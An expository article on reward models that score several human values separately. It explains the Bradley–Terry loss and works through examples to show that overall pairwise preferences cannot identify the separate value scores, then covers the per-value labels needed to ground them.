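# Representing several human values separately in reward models learned from pairwise preferences

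## What does it mean for a reward model to represent values separately?

A reward model is a neural network that scores an AI system's responses, with higher scores for better responses. Developers use these scores as the reward when they train a language model or a robot by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. To build a reward model, they usually show people two responses, ask which is better, and fit the network to the answers. Those answers depend on several values at once, where a value is a named standard for judging responses, such as honesty, safety or comfort. A conventional reward model combines the values into one score, but some newer models give a score for each value. This raises the questions of what such a model has to learn from and how anyone can tell whether its scores follow the values they are named after.

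For language models, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes three steps, which are training a model that can follow user questions, training a reward model on human preferences, and optimising the first model against the second. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied these steps to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked the model's outputs, and trained the reward model on data from some 33,000 prompts. They wrote that the result reflected the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than broader "human values".

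### From comparisons to one score

Each training example is a triple of a prompt, the response the rater chose and the response they rejected, which together record a pairwise preference. The preference is overall if the rater judged all things considered, without saying which value decided the matter. Comparisons are popular because they are easy to give. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) notes that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can often say with confidence which of two answers is safer or more accurate.

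Scores come out of these choices by way of the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The training loss for one triple is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

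loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the model scores both responses equally, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.05 if the chosen response scores 3 points higher than the rejected one, and rises to 3.05 if it scores 3 points lower. Training lowers the average loss over the dataset, which pushes the scores of chosen responses up and those of rejected ones down. The push is strongest for pairs where the model scored the rejected response much higher.

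The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change any predicted preference. Zhao concludes that a raw score doesn't measure absolute quality. A score of 1.2 means only that a response ranks above one with a score of 0.7 on the same prompt.

The network has two parts, a backbone and a head. The backbone is a language model that converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called features. The head is a small layer that multiplies each feature by a learned coefficient and adds up the results. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for inspecting reward models, describes the usual head as a single linear functional, so whatever the backbone has computed about a response can affect the score only along one direction in the space of features. The backbone may well hold distinct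 information about honesty and about tone, but a single head combines it all into one score.

### The reward vector and a worked example

Zhao illustrates the loss of information with two answers to a medical prompt. One is cautious and expresses uncertainty, while the other is shorter but omits an important caveat. The rater chooses the cautious answer. We can't tell from the label how much the rater valued caution or concision, or how the same rater would judge two longer answers.

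A model with separate scores replaces the single number r with a reward vector R = (R₁, …, Rₘ), in which each entry is the response's value score for one of m values. To compare responses overall, it needs weights w = (w₁, …, wₘ), which set how much each value counts. The overall score is the weighted sum

w·R = w₁R₁ + … + wₘRₘ.

Suppose a patient asks what a scan result means. Answer A states the poor prognosis plainly and stops there. Answer B is warm and reassuring but vague about the prognosis. A scores 2 for candour and 0 for kindness, while B scores 0.5 for candour and 1 for kindness. With weights of 0.6 for candour and 0.4 for kindness, A's overall score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2, and B's is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. The difference is 0.5, so the Bradley–Terry probability that A is preferred to B is σ(0.5), or about 0.62.

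| Answer | Candour | Kindness | Overall, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Overall, weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| B, gentle | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| C, pure comfort | 0 | 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

The mild overall preference of 0.62 combines two strong and opposite ones. A would win with probability σ(1.5), or 0.82, on candour alone, and with probability σ(−1), or 0.27, on kindness alone. A and B are a conflict pair, meaning that each is better on a different value. Their order also depends on the weights, and B scores higher than A when candour's weight drops below 0.4 and kindness takes up the rest. An answer C that offers only comfort, with scores of (0, 3), gets the same overall score as A, 1.2, so a user who saw only the overall scores could not tell A from C.

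Conflict pairs also cause trouble in training. In *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) write the overall reward of an image generator's output as the same kind of weighted sum. They point out that when the overall winner is worse on one dimension, the training loss pushes the model the wrong way on that dimension. In the patient example, a vote for A raises A's kindness score relative to B's, although B is the kinder answer. Votes for B limit the damage by pushing the scores the other way. Under the Bradley–Terry model, B gets about 38% of the votes, and the two effects balance once the overall difference reaches 0.5. But this balance constrains only the weighted sum, so the kindness scores can still be quite wrong. The next section proves that, in general, overall preferences don't determine the scores on each dimension.

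### Values, scores and priorities

The example contains three things that people don't distinguish in ordinary speech. Candour is a value. The 2 that A receives is a response's score on that value. The 0.6 is the priority that a person, or whoever sets the weights, gives to one value relative to others. A set of such priorities is a value system.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) formally defines values and value systems for sequential decisions, where the things to compare are trajectories (sequences of states and actions). A value is at first only a label. It gets its meaning in a given domain from a ranking of trajectories, with ties allowed, by how well they accord with it. The rankings for all the values together make up a grounding. A reward vector implements the grounding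 if each entry, summed over the steps of a trajectory, reproduces the ranking for its value. A person's value system is a set of positive weights, one for each value, that add up to one.

Two doctors may agree on which answers are kind but disagree about how much kindness should count, or they may weigh kindness equally but disagree about whether a blunt answer can be kind. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people in a society nearly agree on what values mean but differ in their priorities, and they give medicine as an example. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar assumption and splits the learning problem in two, so that an algorithm first learns the shared grounding and then each agent's priorities. This assumption allows one reward vector to serve everybody, but it is much less safe for a word like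 "fairness" than for "fuel consumption".

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that methods for interpreting a single-head reward model cannot distinguish values that a population shares from values that vary among individuals.

The weighted sum is also an assumption. It lets enough of one value compensate for having none of another, which is how answer C, with no candour, ties with A. Someone who thinks a doctor must never fall below some minimum of candour cannot express that view through weights alone. The weights also need not be fixed. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) models a judgement with a vector of quality dimensions and a vector of weights, both of which depend on the prompt and the two responses. Safety may then have the largest weight when a user asks about poisons and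 almost no weight in an algebra problem.

In reinforcement learning, "value" has long meant the reward a system can expect to collect from a given state onwards. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) complain in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that this usage muddles the literature on RLHF, where "human values" usually refers to moral or ethical principles. Here the word always refers to human values.

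### What the training has to add

Auxiliary supervision means training labels and loss terms for individual values, on top of the loss on overall preferences. In its simplest form the total loss is

L = L_overall + λ₁L₁ + … + λₘLₘ,

where L_k measures the error of the score for value k and λ_k sets how strongly that error counts. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes one architecture for it: a shared backbone, one head for the overall preference and further heads for particular attributes, each of them a linear function of the same features. Sharing has an obvious attraction, since all the data can improve the features, and an equally obvious danger, since every head then draws on features that the other losses have shaped. Another design begins with separate networks. *LexReward* (2026), on rewards for Chinese legal language models, trains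 one Bradley–Terry model for each of three dimensions of an answer and afterwards merges their parameters into a single model, which saves running three backbones.

A grounding signal is information that ties one score to one named value, such as a rating of candour or a comparison on candour alone. It gives the loss term something to compare the score with. Without it, a head named "kindness" is just an extra output. In the patient example, a rater would give three labels for the same two answers, preferring A overall, A on candour and B on kindness. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use data of this form, with one label for a person's overall preference and one for each value, and a label of 0.5 for indifference. Collecting these labels takes more annotation. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, count each pair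 under each value as a separate query, so labelling a pair on five values takes five queries instead of one. Their method therefore selects, for each pair, only the values whose labels are expected to teach the model most.

### Why researchers want separate scores

One advantage of representing values separately is that users can change the weights later. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, start from the fact that stakeholders weigh the same qualities differently, so averaging their preferences into one favours some stakeholders' priorities over others'. With a reward vector, changing the weights from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.3 and 0.7 takes one multiplication per score, as the last column of the table shows. However, this does not update a language model that developers have already optimised for the old weights. Tsoi and Dönmez tried two shortcuts, using the model trained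 for the nearest weights and blending the parameters of two neighbouring models, but neither consistently matched a model trained directly for the new weights.

Separate scores may also show why a response was rated highly. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, imagine a reward model whose high score for a response is due 40% to helpfulness and 60% to length. Anyone who sees that split can spot a bias towards long answers and set the weight on length to zero. But if the helpfulness score itself rises with length, then length accounts for more than 60% of the total, and setting its weight to zero removes only part of the bias. Wang and colleagues found this problem in their own model, ArmoRM, where most of the value scores correlated strongly with verbosity and had to be corrected by subtraction.

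*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a vector makes explicit the trade-offs that a scalar leaves implicit. Choosing A over B means accepting one unit less of kindness for 1.5 units more of candour, and a hospital can debate whether to accept that trade-off. It can also reject any answer whose candour falls below a threshold, a kind of rule that a weighted sum alone cannot express.

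### Separability and correlation

All these uses rely on separability, which means that each score tracks its own value even where the values conflict, and can change without changing the others. If someone adds a sympathetic opening to answer A without changing its medical content, the kindness score should rise from 0 and the candour score should stay at 2. If the candour score changes too, the scores are entangled.

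Scores for separately represented values can still be correlated, because good answers are often good in several ways. The relation between two values can also change from prompt to prompt. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives two examples from a language model with separate output heads for helpfulness and honesty. When asked for a script that finds credit card numbers in files, the helpfulness head produced a usable program with a factual mistake, the honesty head avoided the mistake, and an equal mixture of the two combined their strengths. When asked what Real Madrid's president thought about Ronaldo's contract, the helpfulness head gave an answer containing speculation beyond the source passage, while the honesty head's answer kept to what the passage supported.

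Tsoi and Dönmez measured such relations. In HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, helpfulness and correctness favour different responses in only 2.7% of the pairs with a preference on both. The correlation between ArmoRM's scores for the two values, over responses generated by a language model, was 0.98. This correlation is somewhat suspect because ArmoRM's value scores all depend on verbosity. Scores can also be highly correlated even when ratings conflict more often. For helpfulness and honesty in UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings by GPT-4, the correlation was still 0.85, but the ratings conflicted in 18% of pairs.

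The HelpSteer figure shows how easily entanglement can go unnoticed. A "helpfulness" score that copied the correctness ratings would pick the response rated more helpful in 97.3% of those pairs, and only the remaining 2.7% could reveal the copying. Yet some methods for preparing preference data keep only the pairs on which all values agree. Vu and colleagues found that indiscriminately excluding conflict pairs, those on which values disagree, can make the language model worse. Jang and colleagues trained an image generator only on conflict pairs, with a label for each dimension, and got better results than standard training on randomly chosen pairs.

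## Can overall preferences alone reveal the separate values?

Overall preferences cannot reveal the separate values. The values are not identifiable from this kind of data, meaning that even an unlimited amount of it would not determine them. Unlimited votes can show how strongly people favour each response overall, but many different reward vectors predict exactly the same votes, and some of them rank responses wrongly on kindness or candour. Researchers have tried pooling raters, offering them more answers than "A" or "B", and searching the backbone's features for structure. These methods recover real information about people's preferences, but naming the values still requires information from another source.

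### What one rater's votes determine

Suppose a rater votes on every pair of answers to a prompt so often that we know the exact vote shares. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the odds for A over B equals A's overall score minus B's. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that such scores exist exactly when the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons, and that the scores are then unique up to an added constant. In the patient example, the log-odds of 0.5 for A over B, −0.5 for B over C and 0 for C over A add up to zero. So the votes determine the overall scores of A, B and C, which are 1.2, 0.7 and 1.2 up to a constant added to all three.

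Real votes can fail this test. Xing found that people's votes between language models on the website Chatbot Arena have a cyclic component that is larger than sampling noise and that no single score can represent. The rest of the argument assumes that an overall score exists and concerns what can be inferred from it about its parts.

Take any invertible m × m matrix M, that is, any linear mixing of the m value scores that another matrix can undo. Replace the reward vector R by R′ = MR and the weights w by w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw. The new overall score is

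w′·R′ = wᵀM⁻¹MR = wᵀR = w·R.

Every overall score is the same as before, so every predicted vote and the training loss are the same too. More data can't help, because the overall scores are the same for all responses, including those nobody has compared yet.

In the patient example, candour can stay as it is while the sum of kindness and candour replaces kindness. The overall scores stay the same if the weights are 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for candour and 0.4 for the new "kindness".

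| Answer | Candour | Kindness | Mixed "kindness" | Overall, original | Overall, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.2 |
| B, gentle | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.7 |
| C, pure comfort | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 |

The mixed model predicts every vote correctly, but it ranks the blunt answer A as kinder than the gentle answer B. If a hospital put all the weight on "kindness" to get gentler answers, the model would still rank A above B, whereas the true kindness scores would rank B higher. Requiring the weights to add up to one doesn't solve the problem. Multiplying both mixed scores by 0.6 and dividing the weights by 0.6 makes the weights 1/3 and 2/3 and leaves the overall scores unchanged.

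With only one set of weights, many pairs of scores besides linear mixtures of candour and kindness produce the same overall score. For example, the "candour" score could be the number of commas in the answer, and the "kindness" score could be the overall score minus 0.6 times the number of commas, all divided by 0.4. The weighted sum would still be correct for every answer. Because the votes fit all these pairs equally well, the pair a real network learns depends on its starting parameters and training procedure. Linear heads don't prevent mixing either, because a mixture of linear functions of the features is also a linear function of the features.

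Overall preferences don't even show how many values lie behind them. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, prove this for a family of choice models that includes Bradley–Terry. Suppose a person scores each case on its own under several priorities and always combines those scores by a weighted sum. That person's answers have exactly the same probabilities as those of someone who has a single score, and any single score can arise in this way.

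### Pooling raters with different priorities

A second rater with different weights adds information. Suppose this rater has the other weights from the patient example, 0.3 for candour and 0.7 for kindness. If the dataset records who cast each vote, the two value scores have to reproduce both raters' overall scores for each answer, so the comma trick fails.

Linear mixing is still possible, however. If the rows of a matrix W are the raters' weights, the overall scores are WR. Since WR = (WM⁻¹)(MR), the mixed scores MR fit all the raters at once, with each rater's weights adjusted to match. If the weights and the scores vary enough to span all m dimensions, these mixtures are the only other exact solutions with m values, apart from added constants. Pooling thus narrows the possibilities from arbitrary functions to linear mixtures. If the dataset doesn't record who voted, it contains less information,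 because the vote shares average over raters with different overall scores.

It seems natural to require non-negative weights, because nobody counts candour or kindness against an answer. This requirement rules out some mixtures. If we replace kindness with kindness plus candour, the second rater's weight on kindness stays at 0.7 but their weight on candour becomes 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is not allowed. More generally, if we add t times candour to kindness, a rater's weight on candour falls by t times their weight on kindness. The second rater's weight on candour stays non-negative only if t is at most 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. A overtakes B on "kindness" only when t exceeds 0.67, so the second rater's votes rule out that error.

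Non-negative weights don't rule out subtracting one value from another. If "kindness" means kindness minus candour, the raters' weights become (1, 0.4) and (1, 0.7), all positive, and every overall score is still correct. But an answer now loses "kindness" for being frank. An answer as kind as B but with a candour of 2 would score −1 for "kindness", against 0.5 for B. Non-negative weights also allow the two scores to swap names. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues avoid these problems by giving their algorithm labels for each value as well as people's overall choices.

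*Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) seems to reach a more hopeful result. In its setup, each trajectory has a reward vector of d objectives, and the preference directions form a cone made up of the admissible weight vectors and all their positive multiples. The cone is called Pareto-identifiable if an estimator can, with high probability, return a cone whose every direction lies within a small angle ε of a true one. By their theorem, this takes on the order of d/ε² comparisons, times a factor for the desired confidence. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry noise and that the differences between reward vectors are bounded and span all d dimensions.

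But the proof runs a logistic regression on the differences between the trajectories' reward vectors, so the learner must already have the value scores and estimates only the weights. In the patient example, a learner with the scores knows that A minus B is (1.5, −1) and A minus C is (2, −3). Log-odds of 0.5 and 0 then give two equations, 1.5w₁ − w₂ = 0.5 and 2w₁ − 3w₂ = 0, which yield the true weights of 0.6 and 0.4. A learner who starts from the mixed scores solves 1.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 0.5 and 2w₁ − w₂ = 0 and gets weights of 0.2 and 0.4, which fit the preferences equally well.

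The proof that several directions can be recovered also relies on subsets of the data designed to cover the extremes of the cone, and collecting them would require some knowledge of who holds which priorities. Another limit is that an estimate containing a single correct direction satisfies the definition, even though it misses everyone else's priorities.

### Letting the judge answer "incomparable"

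A forced choice hides the difference between a mild preference and a hard conflict. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, therefore let the judge of two trajectories give four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. The last answer is meant for conflict pairs. Let δ be the list of differences between the two trajectories on the d objectives. Each answer gets a number:

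- first better: ½(δ₁ + … + δ_d)
- second better: −½(δ₁ + … + δ_d)
- indifferent: α
- incomparable: γ√d · std(δ) + β

Here std(δ) is the standard deviation of the differences, which is large when the objectives conflict. The constant α sets how readily the judge answers "indifferent", β sets how readily the judge answers "incomparable", and γ sets how sensitive the judge is to conflict. The probability of an answer is the exponential of its number divided by the sum of all four exponentials. The model adds the objectives without weights, so a judge's priorities must be included in the utilities.

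After multiplication by the first rater's weights, A beats B by 0.9 on candour and loses by 0.4 on kindness. With α = 0.1, β = 0 and γ = 1, the judge picks A 23% of the time, B 14%, "indifferent" 19% and "incomparable" 44%. In a second pair, the first answer is better by 0.25 on both values. The total difference is 0.5 for both pairs, and when the judge picks one of the two answers, it is the first 62% of the time in both. But "incomparable" falls to 24% for the second pair, so offering that option provides information that a forced choice would lose.

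How much overall comparisons reveal about the separate values depends on strong assumptions. Drago and colleagues assume that the judge answers exactly as the model describes, that an answer of "incomparable" reflects conflict between objectives rather than confusion, and that the number of objectives is known. The utilities must also be linear functions of k known features, and the comparisons must be sufficiently varied. If x is the difference in features between two trajectories, the matrices xxᵀ must span all symmetric k × k matrices, and at least one difference must occur at two different lengths so that β can be distinguished from conflict. This requires at least k(k + 1)/2 distinct differences, or about 2.1 million for a backbone with 2,048 features.

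Under these assumptions, by their Theorem 3.5, unlimited answers determine the aggregate, which is the sum of the objectives, for every trajectory. The answers determine how far each objective departs from the average of the objectives only up to a common scale, because doubling all these departures and halving γ leaves every answer's probability unchanged. The remaining ambiguity depends on the number of objectives.

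With two objectives, the only other ambiguity is which objective is which. But the unknown scale can still make the model rank answers wrongly on an objective. For A and B, the average difference is 0.25, with the difference on candour 0.65 above it and the difference on kindness 0.65 below. A developer who fixes γ at 3 when the true value is 1 shrinks these departures from the average to a third of their size. The fitted differences are 0.47 on candour and 0.03 on kindness, so the model again wrongly ranks A as the kinder answer, even though it predicts all four probabilities correctly.

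With three or more objectives, infinitely many rotations and reflections of the departures fit equally well. Suppose one answer beats another by 1 on candour, ties on kindness and loses by 1 on brevity. Rotating all the data by 30 degrees changes these differences to a lead of 1.15 on candour and a loss of 0.58 on both kindness and brevity, so the two answers no longer tie on kindness. The judge's judgements stay the same because the rotation doesn't change the sum or the standard deviation.

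Drago and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees become vacuous beyond three objectives, and they conjecture that four possible answers can never identify an arbitrary number of them. Training is also harder than with ordinary votes. They prove that no model meeting their basic requirements has a convex loss when there are two or more objectives, so training can stop at a solution that is only locally best. For any number of objectives, however, the behaviour that is best for the sum under the learned rewards is also best for it under the true ones, so the ambiguity is harmless to a developer who will never change the weights.

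### Choosing among three responses

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) examines whether choices can show that people who like one response also tend to like another. In its correlated probit model, each person has a utility for every response and picks the available response with the highest utility. Across the population, the utilities follow a joint normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which measures how they vary together.

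For three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of the mean utilities μ and their covariance Σ provably give the same choice probabilities for every pair. The simplest case is μ = 0, where every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations. Suppose that in this case the responses are a plain answer, a near-copy of it and a gentle answer, and that people who like the plain answer also like its copy. If people choose among all three, the gentle answer gets about half the votes and the plain ones about a quarter each. If the three utilities were independent and equally variable, each answer would get a third. The two cases differ only in the three-way votes, since every pair splits 50–50 in both.

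Within the model, unlimited data on which response people choose from every set of three determine μ and Σ uniquely, once the utilities are centred and put on a common scale. Their centre and scale have to be fixed by convention because they cannot be determined from choices. The proof assumes that the utilities are normally distributed and that their covariance matrix has full rank apart from the direction lost to centring. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also report better personalised predictions on several real datasets.

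However, the correlations in Σ are between responses, and inferring values from them takes a further step. If each person's utility for response i is a weighted sum w·Rᵢ, and the weights vary across people with covariance Ω, then the covariance between responses i and j is RᵢᵀΩRⱼ. Replacing each R by MR and Ω by (M⁻¹)ᵀΩM⁻¹ gives the same number, so the basic ambiguity returns. Three-way choices can show that two answers appeal to the same people, but not whether the reason is candour or brevity.

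### Directions in the backbone's features

Another approach starts from the features a backbone has already learned. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, propose Decomposed Reward Models, which get many heads from ordinary votes without training any of them. For each pair, the method subtracts the rejected response's features from the chosen response's. It then applies principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Each direction serves as a head, so 2,048 features give 2,048 heads.

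This step makes little use of the votes. If every rater had voted the other way, each difference would change sign, but the covariance matrix that determines the directions would be the same. The analysis therefore doesn't show which end of a direction is the good one, and Luo and colleagues note that both signs need considering. They derive a link between principal components and preference learning from an approximation for small score differences, and they describe the relationship as approximate.

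They ran the method on 550,000 pairs, labelled partly by people and partly by GPT models, and tested it on two sets of new pairs. RewardBench covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The Reasonable Preference Reversal set (RPR) tests whether a model picks the response that is better on a stated criterion, and they used five criteria with over 80 examples each. With Gemma-2B, a small reward model, as the backbone, the best of the first 100 heads picked the more humorous response in 96.4% of pairs, compared with 69.0% for a single head trained on the same votes. On user-friendliness, the best head reached 79.8% and the trained head 50.6%.

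Picking the best of 100 heads using the test examples inflates the measured accuracy. Selection alone doesn't explain an accuracy of 96.4%, since the best of 100 heads that guessed at random would reach only about 64% on 80 examples. But head 9 scored highest on both humour and user-friendliness, and head 12 scored highest on both storytelling and linguistic creativity, so neither is a good candidate for representing a single criterion.

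In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues combined 100 heads into one score for each criterion, giving more weight to heads that fitted a few labelled pairs for that criterion (5 on RPR and 15 on RewardBench). They repeated this with 20 different draws of pairs, and the table gives the average accuracy.

| Backbone and test set | One trained head | Several trained heads | Random heads, uniform | Random heads, Gaussian | Principal components |
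|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, RewardBench | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.787 | 0.786 | 0.814 |
| Gemma-2B, RPR | 0.714 | 0.721 | 0.848 | 0.771 | 0.900 |
| Llama-3-8B, RewardBench | 0.871 | 0.873 | 0.857 | 0.868 | 0.885 |
| Llama-3-8B, RPR | 0.844 | 0.832 | 0.823 | 0.875 | 0.931 |

Principal components did best in every row. Heads pointing in random directions are a fairer comparison than the single trained head, which had no access to the labelled pairs for each criterion. On RPR with Gemma-2B, principal components scored 18.6 points higher than the single head, and random heads scored 13.4 points higher. So most of the improvement came from having many directions and a few labels to choose among them. Principal components had a clearer advantage with an ordinary instruction-tuned backbone, Gemma-2-9B. They scored 0.796 on RPR, compared with 0.746 for the single trained head and 0.630 for uniform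 random heads.

All of this could hold even if the directions don't correspond to values. Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much the features vary along them, and a backbone's features may vary greatly with length or format. It also keeps the directions at right angles, but the directions for helpfulness and correctness, for example, may be close together, in which case at most one of them can match a principal component. Any rotation of the full set of heads can also be combined to give the same scores, so accurate predictions from a combination of heads can't show that each head represents a separate value.

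The weights that Luo and colleagues obtained for storytelling correlated at about 0.87 with those for humour and for linguistic creativity, so the three criteria drew on much the same heads. They didn't examine the heads by hand to find out what each represents, and they warn that the method doesn't control this. They used the five labelled pairs to connect the heads to named criteria, so the experiment relied on a little information beyond overall preferences.

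### When people have no overall preference to report

So far the argument has assumed that the rater has an overall preference and reports it with some noise. Flanigan and Si question this because of what they call internal pluralism, the idea that one person may judge by several priorities, each with its own authority. In their example, a person judges whether a runaway trolley should hit a thousand strangers or their own mother. Someone who cares about both saving lives and protecting family may have no considered answer, but a forced choice would still record a preference.

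Their model measures the evidence for each option separately. In the patient example, the first rater's weighted evidence is 0.9 for A, from candour, and 0.4 for B, from kindness, so the difference is 0.5 and the total is 1.3. A person is in conflict if the difference is less than a set fraction of the total, and indifferent if the total is too small to matter. Here the difference is 38% of the total, so a person who needs at least 40% to decide would be in conflict, although the Bradley–Terry model converts the same numbers to a 62% preference for A. In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that learning suffered when undecided people had to choose and resolved their indecision in ways the learner didn't expect. The losses were large on some measures and modest on others. Letting simulated people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed.

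Xing points out that votes can also be close because raters may miss a large difference that takes effort to see, as when a fluent answer is subtly misleading. Votes alone can't separate the size of a difference from the attention raters gave it. Uneven attention can even reverse the order of two items in a ranking. In an example with three items, the majority picks the better item in every pair, but the fitted Bradley–Terry scores put the second-best item first. A near-even vote between A and B might therefore mean that they are about equally good, that raters overlooked something, or that one is much more candid and the other much kinder.

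Some priorities never show up in pairwise votes. A person may want a medical assistant to be as candid with poor patients as with rich ones. No single pair of answers can satisfy or violate that wish, because it concerns how the assistant treats many patients. Flanigan and Si analyse priorities of this kind, such as equal treatment and looking after whoever is worst off. In one of their examples, a rule hands out two goods, one at a time, to two people. An egalitarian wants each person to get one, so the right recipient of the first good depends on who gets the second. Asked about the first good alone, the egalitarian has equally strong reasons for both answers. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority gives equally strong reasons for both answers to every question, removing it from the model changes none of the predicted answers, so no amount of pairwise data can show that the person holds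 it.

Flanigan and Si propose that developers keep using comparisons, but also ask people for their priorities directly, in writing or through structured questions, and then interpret each comparison in light of those priorities.

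## What must a grounding signal supply, and where does it come from?

A grounding signal has to rule out the mixtures of values that overall preferences allow. People and language models can both provide it by comparing or rating responses on a single value. Comparisons and ratings determine different things about what the model learns. Both contain errors, and an error shared by all the labels for a value becomes part of what the model learns as that value.

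### What comparisons and ratings fix

If raters compare answers on candour alone, the log-odds of their votes give the differences in candour. In the patient example, these are 1.5 for A over B and 0.5 for B over C, so A must score 2 points more than C even if nobody compared those two. A chain of comparisons fixes every difference between the answers it connects. If raters had compared only A with B and C with a fourth answer D, nothing would connect the two pairs, and the scores of C and D could both rise by 10 without changing any predicted vote.

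Raters normally compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt's scores are shifted by their own unknown constant. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that a response that scores 4 on one prompt may therefore be worse than a response that scores 2 on another. This is a serious problem for a hospital that wants to reject all answers below a minimum level of candour, because the same threshold would be strict for some questions and lax for others.

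Ratings can solve this problem. The raters for HelpSteer2 gave each response a number from 0 to 4 on each of five attributes, and the model learned to predict these numbers by minimising the squared error. A 3 then means the same on every prompt if raters use the scale in the same way. If a strict rater scores one set of prompts and a generous rater scores another, their difference adds a new offset between prompts. Wang, Dong and colleagues had each rater score both answers to a prompt one after the other, which helps keep the difference between the two scores accurate even when a rater is too generous to both. Squared error also treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, which may not match how raters use the scale.

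### Labels for candour don't secure kindness

Suppose raters vote overall and also label candour, but nobody labels kindness. Adding t times candour to kindness, one of the mixtures that fit the overall votes, leaves the candour score itself untouched. If R₁ and R₂ are the true scores for candour and kindness, with weights w₁ and w₂, the weight on candour falls to w₁ − tw₂ and the overall score stays the same:

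(w₁ − tw₂)R₁ + w₂(R₂ + tR₁) = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂.

The model therefore predicts every overall vote and every candour label correctly for any value of t. With t = −1, which penalises frankness, the "kindness" scores of A, B and C become −2, 0.5 and 3. Testing the candour score more thoroughly can't expose the error, because that score is already correct.

The candour labels do prevent a comma count from being added to one score and offset in the other. Once the candour score is correct, any kindness score that fits the votes must have the form aR₂ + tR₁, where a rescales kindness and t mixes in candour. That leaves two unknown numbers instead of an unknown function. But if there are three values, only one is labelled, and all the votes come from one set of weights, an arbitrary function such as a comma count can again be added to one unlabelled score and offset in the other.

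Developers who knew the weights could calculate kindness as the remainder, (overall score − w₁R₁)/w₂. But this remainder would also include everything else that swayed the raters, such as length. Dividing by w₂ = 0.4 would also turn an error of 0.1 in the overall score into an error of 0.25 in kindness.

A few direct labels for kindness are a safer remedy. If the vote shares are exact, two comparisons can be enough to recover the kindness score. Suppose a candidate score gives weight a to kindness and weight t to candour. The log-odds on kindness are −1 for A over B and −3 for A over C, which gives −a + 1.5t = −1 and −3a + 2t = −3. The only solution is a = 1 and t = 0, the true kindness score. But some pairs don't settle the weights. If the better answer leads by 1 on both values in one pair and by 2 on both in another, the equations are a + t = 1 and 2a + 2t = 2, and a score that is half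 kindness and half candour also fits. Raters can prevent this by labelling conflict pairs, in which the two values favour different answers, along with ordinary pairs.

### Two anchors fix a mean and a variance

A proof from 2026 works out what labels on single responses add in a related problem. When raters split over a pair, a developer may want to know both how good a response is on average and how much opinions of it vary. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, model a response's utility as normally distributed, with mean r and standard deviation s. Then

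P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adding a constant to every mean changes none of these probabilities, and neither does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. Preferences alone therefore can't identify the means and variances.

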